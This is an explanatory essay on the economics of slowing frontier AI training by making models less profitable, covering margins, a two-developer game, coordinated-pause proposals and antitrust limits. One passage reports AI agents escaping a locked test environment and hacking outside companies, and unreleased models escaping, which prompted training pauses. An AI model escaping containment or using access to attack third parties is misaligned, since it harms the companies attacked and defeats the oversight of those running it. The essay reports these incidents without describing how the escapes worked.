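# Slowing frontier AI training by lowering the market value of models

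## What is proposed, and how frontier training is paid for

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or beyond the best existing capability. Only a handful of companies attempt such runs. The cost has climbed steeply, and companies pay it largely because they expect to sell the use of the finished model. Some people who want AI development to go more slowly think that if trained models earned much less money, the companies and their backers might stop paying for ever larger runs without a regulator ordering them to. A market slowdown is a fall in frontier training that comes from poor commercial returns, without any order or agreement to stop.

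The reasoning has four links:

1. Models become cheap, or so alike that buyers choose among them by price.
2. The return that a developer can expect from its next training run falls.
3. Investors, or the developer's own managers, withhold capital.
4. Developers start fewer runs, or smaller ones.

No canonical text sets out the whole proposal. The closest is *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a post of a few hundred words on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about risks from AI. It was posted under the name Ebenezer Dukakis, apparently in the autumn of 2024, since the replies treat a contested American election as a coming risk. Dukakis argued that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, loses money every year and constantly needs new investment to keep training models, which investors will provide only if they expect it to charge more than its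 computing costs. In his account, OpenAI can do that if its models are uniquely good or if customers find it a nuisance to switch, so he proposed making switching easier with free software. One commenter objected that investors were betting on OpenAI eventually winning outright, so the loyalty of its present customers hardly affected what they would pay for a stake. Dukakis answered that a company losing billions a year must sooner or later raise money from people who care about profit and loss.

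Dukakis wants to reduce investment. Other writers only predict that it will fall, and they disagree about whether that would be good. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a July 2026 post, reproduced by onusoz (2026), that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) "deter further AI capex", meaning capital expenditure on chips and data centres. He thinks this leads to state-provided AI, which he called "a dystopian hellscape", as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Nathan Lambert shares the forecast but welcomes it. His essay on a strong Chinese open-weight model, Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, describes two ways that lower margins slow progress. Developers have less profit to reinvest, and the market puts a lower long-run value on them, which makes it harder for them to raise money. Lambert doubts,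 though, that either effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

Failure in the financial markets would not necessarily end the training either. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Sanders, argues that shares in both companies may prove worthless, and that the US government should then take the companies over and run them as public laboratories. Training would continue, at a scale based on its costs and benefits to the public.

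The wish to slow AI predates the proposal to do so by lowering the market value of models. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the option of slowing it. Her first example of a slowdown was a decline in general funding. She also objected to treating any finite economic disincentive as negligible beside the supposedly omnipotent incentives to build. Much of her essay argues that restraint is ordinary. For example, people avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody would gain by eating it. A market slowdown would work similarly, since developers would hold back without a treaty when they had nothing to gain by building. However, Grace's builders hold back from dangerous AI because they see that it would be bad for them, whereas developers in a market slowdown hold back because building is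 unprofitable at the time, and can start again when that changes. Grace's list of measures does not include making models cheaper, and one measure on it, that laboratories should publish less helpful research, would if anything keep good models scarcer and more expensive.

### Training, inference and the earning window

Developers sell access to a model by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Training happens before the first sale, while inference, which is running the finished model for users, costs money at every use. The analyst Ben Thompson illustrates the difference in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. If a company spends $1 million on research, that cost is the same whether its revenue is $100,000 or $100 million. But if each dollar of revenue takes 50 cents of inference to produce, $100 million of revenue brings $50 million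 of inference costs.

The proposal depends on the fact that developers pay for training before they sell access to a model. They cannot get that money back by refusing to sell, so they gain from any sale priced above the cost of inference. If several developers have equally good models, they can undercut each other until the price barely covers inference, and then none of them recovers what it spent on training.

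So far, the companies say that their models are profitable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained how on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025. In his hypothetical example, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million in revenue from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while it spends $10 billion on the one after that. Conventional accounts would show annual losses of $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion. If each model were a separate company, every one with sales so far would have taken in twice what it cost to train. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," The Decoder quotes him as saying; the largest single cost is training the next generation.

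Amodei called his example a cartoon, and it leaves out the cost of inference. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the claim on OpenAI's GPT-5 using publicly reported figures. It now estimates that the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing needed to serve users, was about 30%. An earlier version of the analysis, summarised in Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, put it at 48%, or $2.9 billion on revenue of $6.1 billion. Even that was too little to repay the model's research and development in the four months before a successor replaced it. A 30% margin on the same revenue would be about $1.8 billion. The test is harsh, since some of the research behind GPT-5 presumably went into later models too, but it shows how much recovering a model's development costs depends on how long the model lasts before it is replaced.

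That life is short because a model keeps its price only until the developer or a rival sells something better, or equally good and cheaper. Lambert estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which users can reach only through a developer's or partner's service, by perhaps three to five months, where the usual estimates had been six to nine. In a June 2026 passage excerpted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that developers recoup a significant fraction of the training cost in the few months after release, and then "competition emerges, and margins compress." He was complaining about government restrictions on releases, and argued that each week of delay shortens this period. On the podcast, the interviewer, John Collison, suggested payback times of nine to twelve months. Even nine months would have been far too long for GPT-5. Amodei declined to confirm any figure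 and said only that the business looks "very viable" model by model.

### When a run is worth its cost

The market value of a model is the present value of the margin that it will bring in before something supersedes it, where the margin is what the developer charges for using the model minus what it costs to run. In symbols:

V = Σ (pₜ − cₜ) × qₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over months t = 1 to T

Here p is the price of a million tokens in a given month, c is the cost of running the model to process them, and q is the number of millions of tokens sold. The discount rate is r, which makes later money count for less, and T is the last month before a better or cheaper model takes the customers away. If F is the fixed cost of training, a run is worth starting only if the expected V exceeds F. Money already spent on earlier models does not affect this decision.

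Amodei's $100 million model brings in $200 million of revenue, which this example spreads evenly over twelve months. The example ignores discounting, which changes little over a single year. If inference costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, it comes to $60 million, so V is $140 million and the run is worth starting. (At Thompson's 50 cents, V would be $100 million and the model would only break even.) If competition then pushes the price down by 30% and usage stays the same, revenue drops to $140 million while inference still costs $60 million, so V falls by 43% to $80 million. A developer that saw this coming would not start the run. Usage would have to rise by a quarter to bring V back to $100 million. If the price instead holds but a rival supersedes the model after eight months, V is about $93 million, and the run is again not worth starting.

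Someone has to pay F before any of V arrives. At OpenAI in 2025, it was mostly investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, figures that Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic is closer to covering its own costs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which examines the company's filing for its public share sale, reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Google and Meta can pay for training with profits from their other businesses.

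Expected revenue limits how much a developer will risk spending, even when investors are willing to fund it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei was spending less than the largest technology companies because, he said, even a slight miscalculation could sink Anthropic. Even so, by October, on Mowshowitz's reading, the company had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

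### Price, margin, share price and return

A token price, a margin, a share price and the return on a new training run can all move separately, so news that "AI is getting cheaper" or that "AI stocks are falling" may not be evidence that the chain has begun to work. In the invented figures below, the token price falls tenfold and the margin stays the same.

| | Price per million tokens | Running cost per million tokens | Tokens sold | Total margin |
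|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $5 | 100 trillion | $500 million |
| Cheaper inference | $1 | $0.50 | 1,000 trillion | $500 million |
| Price war | $6 | $5 | 200 trillion | $200 million |

With cheaper inference, the developer still keeps half of every dollar of revenue, and its total margin stays at $500 million because customers use ten times as many tokens. If usage grew only fivefold, the total would be $250 million. In the price war, the token price falls by just 40% and usage doubles, but the developer loses three-fifths of its total margin because the price falls faster than the running cost.

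The record so far looks more like the case of cheaper inference. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen at a median rate of 50-fold a year. It also reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, a far smaller decline than the fall in prices. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst says Anthropic can make up for falling token prices as long as usage grows faster, and puts its monthly sales at about $5.4 billion in July 2026, up from $3.9 billion months earlier.

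Margins can also shrink for reasons largely unrelated to the price of tokens. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss. According to Sacra, revenue was 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, and Anthropic attributed the decline in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The ratio is not a gross margin, because computing and infrastructure spending covers more than serving customers.

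Share prices are an even poorer guide. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% the day after Kimi K3 appeared, with chip makers prominent in the sell-off. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time, and the drop took no cash from either. A low valuation matters when a developer wants to sell new shares, because it must give up more of the company to raise the same money. Headline losses can mislead in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz traces an $80 billion "loss" in Anthropic's filing to a rise in the value of its stock, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares.

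The investment rule is a test of the return on a new run, which depends on F as much as on V. Training costs have been rising about fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* At that rate, the successor to the $100 million model above would cost $500 million. If revenue doubles and the percentage margin stays the same, the successor brings in $280 million, twice its predecessor's $140 million margin, and the run loses $220 million. Amodei thinks value will keep pace with cost. He says that when a model improves from the level of a good undergraduate to that of a good doctoral student, a pharmaceutical company will often call it worth ten times as much. Raffel is less sure, and compares large models to supersonic airliners, which halved the time of an Atlantic crossing but cost too much for the time saved to be worth it.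 If he is right, frontier training could slow because new runs don't earn a return, even if nobody tries to make models cheap.

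## Why no developer stops alone, and what a smaller prize would change

The investment rule, that a run is worth starting only if V exceeds F, applies to one developer in isolation, but each developer also has to consider its rivals. If it stops and a rival carries on, its customers leave for the rival's better model, and an accident with that model may still hurt the whole industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A smaller prize can end the dilemma without anyone's agreement, but it has to be much smaller, and the reduction has to preserve the developers' current profits.

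### A game with two developers

Suppose that two equally capable developers each decide once whether to start a frontier training run or to hold, without knowing what the other will do. Four quantities matter:

- V is the market value of the new model. A developer that trains alone gets all of it, and if both train they get half each.
- c is the cost of training, which the investment rule called F.
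- h is the harm that each run does to each developer, for example through a security breach that turns customers and governments against the industry.
- S is the profit that each developer makes from its existing models as long as neither trains. Once either trains, customers move to the new model and S disappears.

A developer's own payoff is then:

| | Rival holds | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
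| **Hold** | S | −h |
| **Train** | V − c − h | V/2 − c − 2h |

Let c = 3 and h = 1, in any unit of money. Suppose V = 10 and S = 2. If its rival holds, a developer earns 6 by training and 2 by holding. If its rival trains, the developer earns 0 by training and loses 1 by holding. Training is the better choice in either case, so both developers train and earn nothing, although each would have earned 2 if both had held.

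At other prizes, a developer's choice depends on two thresholds. If its rival holds, training is worthwhile when V is above S + c + h, which is 6 here. If its rival trains, training is worthwhile when V/2 − c − 2h is above −h, which means V must be above 2(c + h), or 8. The developer suffers the harm from its rival's run either way, so that harm cancels out of the second comparison, and each developer weighs only the harm it suffers from its own run.

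| | Both hold | One trains (trainer, holder) | Both train | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, S = 2 | 2 each | 6, −1 | 0 each | Both train |
| V = 7, S = 2 | 2 each | 3, −1 | −1.5 each | One trains |
| V = 5, S = 2 | 2 each | 1, −1 | −2.5 each | Both hold |
| V = 5, S = 0.5 | 0.5 each | 1, −1 | −2.5 each | One trains |
| V = 5, S = 2, plus a prize of 4 that does not depend on sales | 2 each | 5, −1 | −0.5 each | Both train |

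At V = 7 the number of runs falls from two to one, but the frontier still advances. Each developer wants to be the one that trains, and the game doesn't determine which one will. If they can't agree beforehand, in equilibrium each trains with probability two-thirds. Both then train four times in nine, and both hold only one time in nine.

At V = 5 both developers hold without a promise or an inspector, because neither would gain by training even if it were certain that the other was holding. They are also richer than they were at V = 10, where the larger prize led both to race and the race used it up.

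That result depends on S staying at 2, which is a strong assumption because the cheap rival models that would lower the value of the next model also compete with the models that developers sell today. If S falls to 0.5 while V stays at 5, the lower threshold drops to 4.5 and one developer trains again. A developer's incentive to train while its rival holds depends on how much V exceeds S, because the new model replaces its old profits. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point in 1962 about monopolists, who gain less from an invention than a newcomer would because they already have profits to lose. So a measure that made every model cheap would slow training less than one that cut only what the next model could earn.

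The last row adds a prize of 4 for having the most capable model, even if no one pays to use it. This prize could be a military advantage or faster research inside the company, and the developers share it if both train. It raises the total prize to 9, above both thresholds, so the dilemma returns even though commercial value is half what it was.

### What the game leaves out

With more than two developers, a smaller prize reduces the number of training runs long before it stops frontier training. If developers split the prize V equally, another will join as long as its share would be above c + h, which is 4. A prize of 20 therefore supports four runs, a prize of 10 supports two, and a prize of 7 still supports one. An even split may also overstate what developers earn, since a price war could leave two of them sharing far less than V. That would discourage the second run, but not a developer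 that expected to train alone.

The two developers are identical, but real ones differ in their other profits and in how much computing they have already committed to buy. Only money that a developer can still save by holding belongs in c. If most of the chips are already paid for, so that c is 1 instead of 3, both thresholds fall to 4 and both developers train at V = 5. A real developer can also choose a smaller run instead of none.

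The game also happens only once. If the same two developers faced the choice repeatedly, they might hold even at V = 10. Suppose each holds until it sees the other train, and then trains in every later round. Training while the other holds earns 6 once and nothing afterwards, while holding earns 2 every round. Holding is better if a payoff in the next round is worth more than two-thirds of the same payoff now. But this works only if the developers can see each other's runs, and if winning one round does not decide the later ones. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors), gives reasons to doubt both conditions. It points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever carries on while the others pause "could inherit the lead."

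The term h also excludes harm to anyone except the developers, so two developers that hold for their own benefit may still be taking too much or too little risk from the public's point of view. A pause may not even be the best joint outcome for the developers. At V = 10 they earn 4 between them if both hold, but 5 if only one trains, so their best plan would be a single run with shared proceeds. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its charter, which says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

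Developers sometimes stop alone, and h helps to explain why. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another escape, "at a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

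In the game, if h rises from 1 to 3 while V stays at 10, a developer whose rival is training earns −4 by training too and −3 by holding, so it holds. But its rival still does better to train. Once the developer repairs its security, h falls and it has reason to train again. OpenAI's pauses do not refute the claim that competition keeps developers going, because OpenAI was responding to specific failures and no other developer had to follow.

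### Attempts to agree on a slower pace

For an agreement to work, the expected penalty for breaking it has to exceed the gain from training while the rival holds, which is V − c − h − S. That gain is 4 at V = 10 and 1 at V = 7. If a secret run had an even chance of being found out, the penalty would have to be above 8 in the first case but only above 2 in the second. A lower market value would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even where the reduction was too small to stop training by itself.

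So far no agreement has included a penalty. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would.

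The same year Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a narrower scheme that would start only when somebody found a danger:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
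5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The third step addresses the dilemma. Without it, a developer that found a danger in its own model would be the only one to lose time, so it would have a reason not to look very hard. In the weakest of the four versions, only public pressure would make anyone pause. In the others, developers would sign a contract, deal separately with a shared auditor, or obey a law.

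On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In its essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, verifiably did the same under the same conditions. The developers would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks a single company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead. It notes that countries have verified arms agreements before, but that the infrastructure and trust took decades to build.

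Employees took up the idea in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the option to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 when Willison wrote *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. By one early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind.

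Dean Ball also signed, in the same month that he warned that open-weight models would deter investment. The two positions are compatible, because a planned slowdown is very different from one caused by funding running out. Ball did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace the frontier. Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was surprising because his company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would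 show that they were only after favourable regulation or an election-season stunt. His dare doesn't address the companies' central argument that each of them loses by going first.

Amodei said that American companies could slow down together only by as much as their lead over developers in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed more than that, developers outside the agreement who had not slowed would overtake them. A lower market value for models would also affect Chinese companies that train models to sell them, but not a government that wanted the models for itself.

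In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability, and could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin noted that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details the proposal does not change the payoffs in the game, where a developer that trained while its rival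 held would still earn 6 at V = 10.

### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They skip this weighing for a few kinds of agreement, including those to limit output, fix prices or divide up customers, and treat them as illegal *per se*, whatever their purpose.

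An agreed pause looks very much like a limit on output, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
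| Contract | A promise to the other developers | High; a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Intermediate |
| Law | A legal duty | None |

The auditor version is easier to defend because the evaluations could be independent and objective. But one company's failed test would still restrict what another company could produce, as an output agreement does.

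Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the association could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

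A court might not apply the *per se* rule to an agreement to pause. Courts sometimes refuse to apply it to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, or in an industry that could not exist without some agreement between competitors, such as college sport. A court might also be more lenient because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to consider that a developer that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. Felstead also points out that the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

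Nine days after the statements of 12 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow down AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration described the request as an attempt to protect established companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise called it a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law could handle such agreements or whether they needed special protection.

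The suspicion has some basis in the game. At V = 10 and S = 2, both developers gain 2 by agreeing to hold, but only because of h. If h were zero, they would earn 2 each whether they held or raced, and would have no reason to want a pause. If S were 3, though, they would want a pause even with no danger, because they could go on selling their old models without paying for new ones. A regulator can't easily tell the two motives apart.

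A law ordering developers to pause would remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. A market slowdown also avoids the problem, because each developer holds without needing an agreement. When V is 5 and S is 2, training would leave a developer worse off even if its rival held, so it needs no assurance from the rival. Section 1 requires an agreement, and under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, competitors do not violate it merely by watching each other and behaving the same way. Nobody has to inspect data centres either, because a developer would gain nothing by training in secret.

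The developers could not lawfully arrange such a slowdown among themselves, because an agreement on what to charge or how much to build would again fall under Section 1. Felstead gives the example of two developers that set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, which a court could well treat as price fixing. That agreement would also keep margins up and so preserve the reward for the next training run. Antitrust law therefore blocks an agreed pause while protecting the price competition that could bring about a market slowdown. A market slowdown would last only while the payoffs favored it. Two developers that had both held at V = 5 would both train again if V rose above 8, and no agreement would prevent them.

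## How a free rival model changes the return on the next training run

In the game between two developers, V (the value of the next model) and S (the profit from existing ones) had assumed values. A free open-weight model can reduce both, and whether it discourages the next training run depends on which it reduces more.

Jessica Taylor worked out a simple case in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024), a May 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. She asked whether open models make developers race, as people had said. She guessed that they don't, and that they may even discourage racing.

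In her model, one company sells closed models to n identical customers, and running a model costs nothing. A model that cost x to train is worth f(x) dollars a day to each customer. Let x be the training cost of the best open model, and y the higher cost of the company's own. A customer can already have f(x) for nothing, so the most anyone will pay for the better model is f(y) − f(x) a day. Over m days the company earns:

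nm(f(y) − f(x))

This falls as the open model improves, so a company with nothing to sell yet has less reason to train its first model. But a company that already sells y is choosing between y and a still better model, z. Its gain from upgrading is:

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y))

The open model no longer appears in the formula because it lowers the revenue of both closed models by the same amount, which leaves the difference between their revenues unchanged.

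Suppose there are 1 million customers and 300 days of sales, and that a day's use is worth $1 to each customer with the open model, $2 with y and $3 with z. The company would earn $300 million with y and $600 million with z, so the upgrade is worth $300 million. If the open model were worth $1.90 a day instead, the company would earn $30 million with y and $330 million with z. Its present revenue would fall by nine-tenths, but the upgrade would still be worth $300 million.

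To deter the upgrade, an open model has to be better than y. Taylor considers a release that the company expects on day k, with a training cost x′ between y and z. From that day nobody pays for y, and z earns only f(z) − f(x′) per customer. The upgrade is then worth:

nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′))

If the company expects a free model worth $2.50 to be released on day 100, the upgrade gains it $100 million in the first 100 days and another $100 million in the remaining 200. The total is $200 million, so a run that costs $250 million is no longer worth starting.

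| Free model expected on day 100 | Earned with y | Earned with z | Value of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new one | $300 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| Worth $1.90 a day | $120 million | $420 million | $300 million |
| Worth $2.50 a day | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Worth $3 a day | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |

The return also depends on when the rival model is released. If the $2.50 model came out on day 200, the upgrade would be worth $250 million and the run would break even. The company would also expect to break even if it saw a 50% chance of a release on day 100 and a 50% chance of no release.

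Compared with no release, the company loses n(m − k)(f(x′) − f(y)), which is $100 million here. That amount does not depend on z, so the loss is the same for every upgrade beyond the free model. A run that produced a model worth $4 a day would be worth $600 million without the release and $500 million with it, so a company that could train it for $450 million would still go ahead. Among upgrades beyond the free model, the expected release stops only those that would otherwise have made less than $100 million in profit.

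In practice a developer can count on such releases. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that free models match the frontier about six months later, at a fraction of the training cost, and that this will probably continue indefinitely. If a free model as good as z arrives L days after z, the upgrade is worth nL(f(z) − f(y)). In the example, that is $180 million for a lag of six months, and $90 million to $150 million for the three to five months that Lambert estimates. The return on the next run therefore depends much more on how quickly free models follow than on how good today's free model is.

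### Relaxing the assumptions

Taylor calls her assumption of a single seller flawed. If two companies sold y, they would undercut each other until its price fell from $1 a day to the running cost, which is zero here. She thinks real developers avoid this because some models are better than others at particular work, such as programming, and she suggests treating each specialty as a monopoly.

Sales data fit neither picture very well. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models over 138 weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one name in their code. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share and price cuts accounted for almost none,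 so rivals displaced a model mostly by improving on it. In programming, a frontier model's share halved in nine weeks, but in translation it did not decline.

By this measure, Taylor's assumption of 300 days of steady sales is generous. If half the remaining customers left every twelve weeks and nobody replaced them, 300 days would bring in only as much as 111 days at the starting rate. But Taylor also assumes a fixed number of customers, which understates sales in a growing market. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less. The largest developers' revenue has grown more slowly than OpenRouter's, and at their growth rate Zhang and colleagues estimate that the model's revenue would fall by 67% to 78%.

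Adding sellers can also make each of them train faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories competing for a commercial prize that goes to the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds, and that part shrinks as more laboratories join, so each races harder. Gan assumes that three racing laboratories take 18 months to reach this goal from AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that speed. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months.

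If each of these laboratories published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the 69-month pace. Taylor's free model instead slows training by lowering the value of a lead, though her company still has a lead to sell. Real releases are closer to her case, because they come late and companies keep some of their research private. Gan adds that these releases reach foreign rivals.

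The assumption that customers are identical affects which customers the return comes from more than it affects the size of the return. Suppose the $2.50 is an average. Half the customers find the free model as good as z and value it at $3, and the other half find it no better than y and value it at $2. After day 100 the company can still charge the second half $1 a day, which brings in $100 million, so the upgrade is worth $200 million as before.

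*The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect such a split. In coding, mistakes are easy to notice and undo, so a cheap model can test its work and try again. In drug dosing, one mistake can do lasting harm, and customers will pay a lot for slightly better reliability. According to the paper, the gains in work like coding come mainly from better search and tools, whereas in work like dosing they come from better base models, together with checking and monitoring. If that is right, the customers who won't switch to free models are the ones who pay for larger training runs. The theory has not yet been tested against data, and customers who gain nothing from a better model, as may be true of much translation, won't pay for an upgrade however good or bad the free models are.

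Taylor left out running costs because she thought they were small compared with revenue, but at OpenAI they took about two-thirds of revenue in 2025. Open models also cost money to run. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) treats an open model's price as whatever the user pays a cloud provider or spends on its own machines. The algebra still works if f stands for value minus running cost. If y costs 20 cents a day to run and z costs 40, the upgrade is worth $240 million even before any new open model appears, which is less than the $250 million cost of the training run. If the company also expects the $2.50 model on day 100, and that model costs 30 cents a day to run, the upgrade is worth $160 million.

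Taylor's conclusion benefits most from her assumption that open models don't change the cost of training. She lists their effect on that cost among the things she has ignored. An open model that is already released and weaker than y doesn't change the value of upgrading, so if it lowers the cost of training at all, it can only encourage the next run. In the example, a $320 million run would lose money. If the company could save a tenth of that by learning from existing open models, the run would cost $288 million and be worth starting.

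The company that releases an open model may gain in the same way. Jamison and Yu use data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, owners accept this shortfall because they learn from the people who adapt their models and use the lessons in the next generation. The estimates are preliminary, but they suggest that releasing a free model can help its owner prepare the next training run.

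### The need to stay ahead

Some commenters on Taylor's post thought free rivals would speed up training. One imagined a company that wants profit but would rather not advance the frontier as fast as it can. Without open competition, it can make money from its current models and take its time. When free models come close behind, it has to train as fast as possible, and if they catch up it goes bankrupt. Taylor replied that a penalty for going beyond the best open model would only divide the company's revenue by a constant, which would not change her conclusion. The commenter agreed that the story needed a nonlinearity somewhere.

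A developer who especially dislikes falling behind would speed up its next model in response to a free rival. One commenter gave the example of Alice, who has the best open model. She wants AI progress to slow down, but she also wants to stay ahead, for prestige or future market share. When Bob releases a great open model, Alice moves up the release of her next one.

To include this motive in the numerical example, suppose the company would pay $120 million to avoid having a worse model than the best free one. The release on day 100 takes $100 million off the value of the upgrade, but upgrading now also keeps the company ahead. The upgrade is then worth $320 million, more than if no free model were coming. A free rival therefore speeds up training whenever staying ahead is worth more to the company than the revenue the release takes from the upgrade.

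One objection was that founders tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, so poor prospects for profit may take a long time to slow their training. Until then, free rivals push them to stay ahead. The company in Taylor's calculation, by contrast, foresees the poor prospects and responds immediately. Her calculation describes where training ends up once developers believe the forecast, which founders may not do until they have run out of money.

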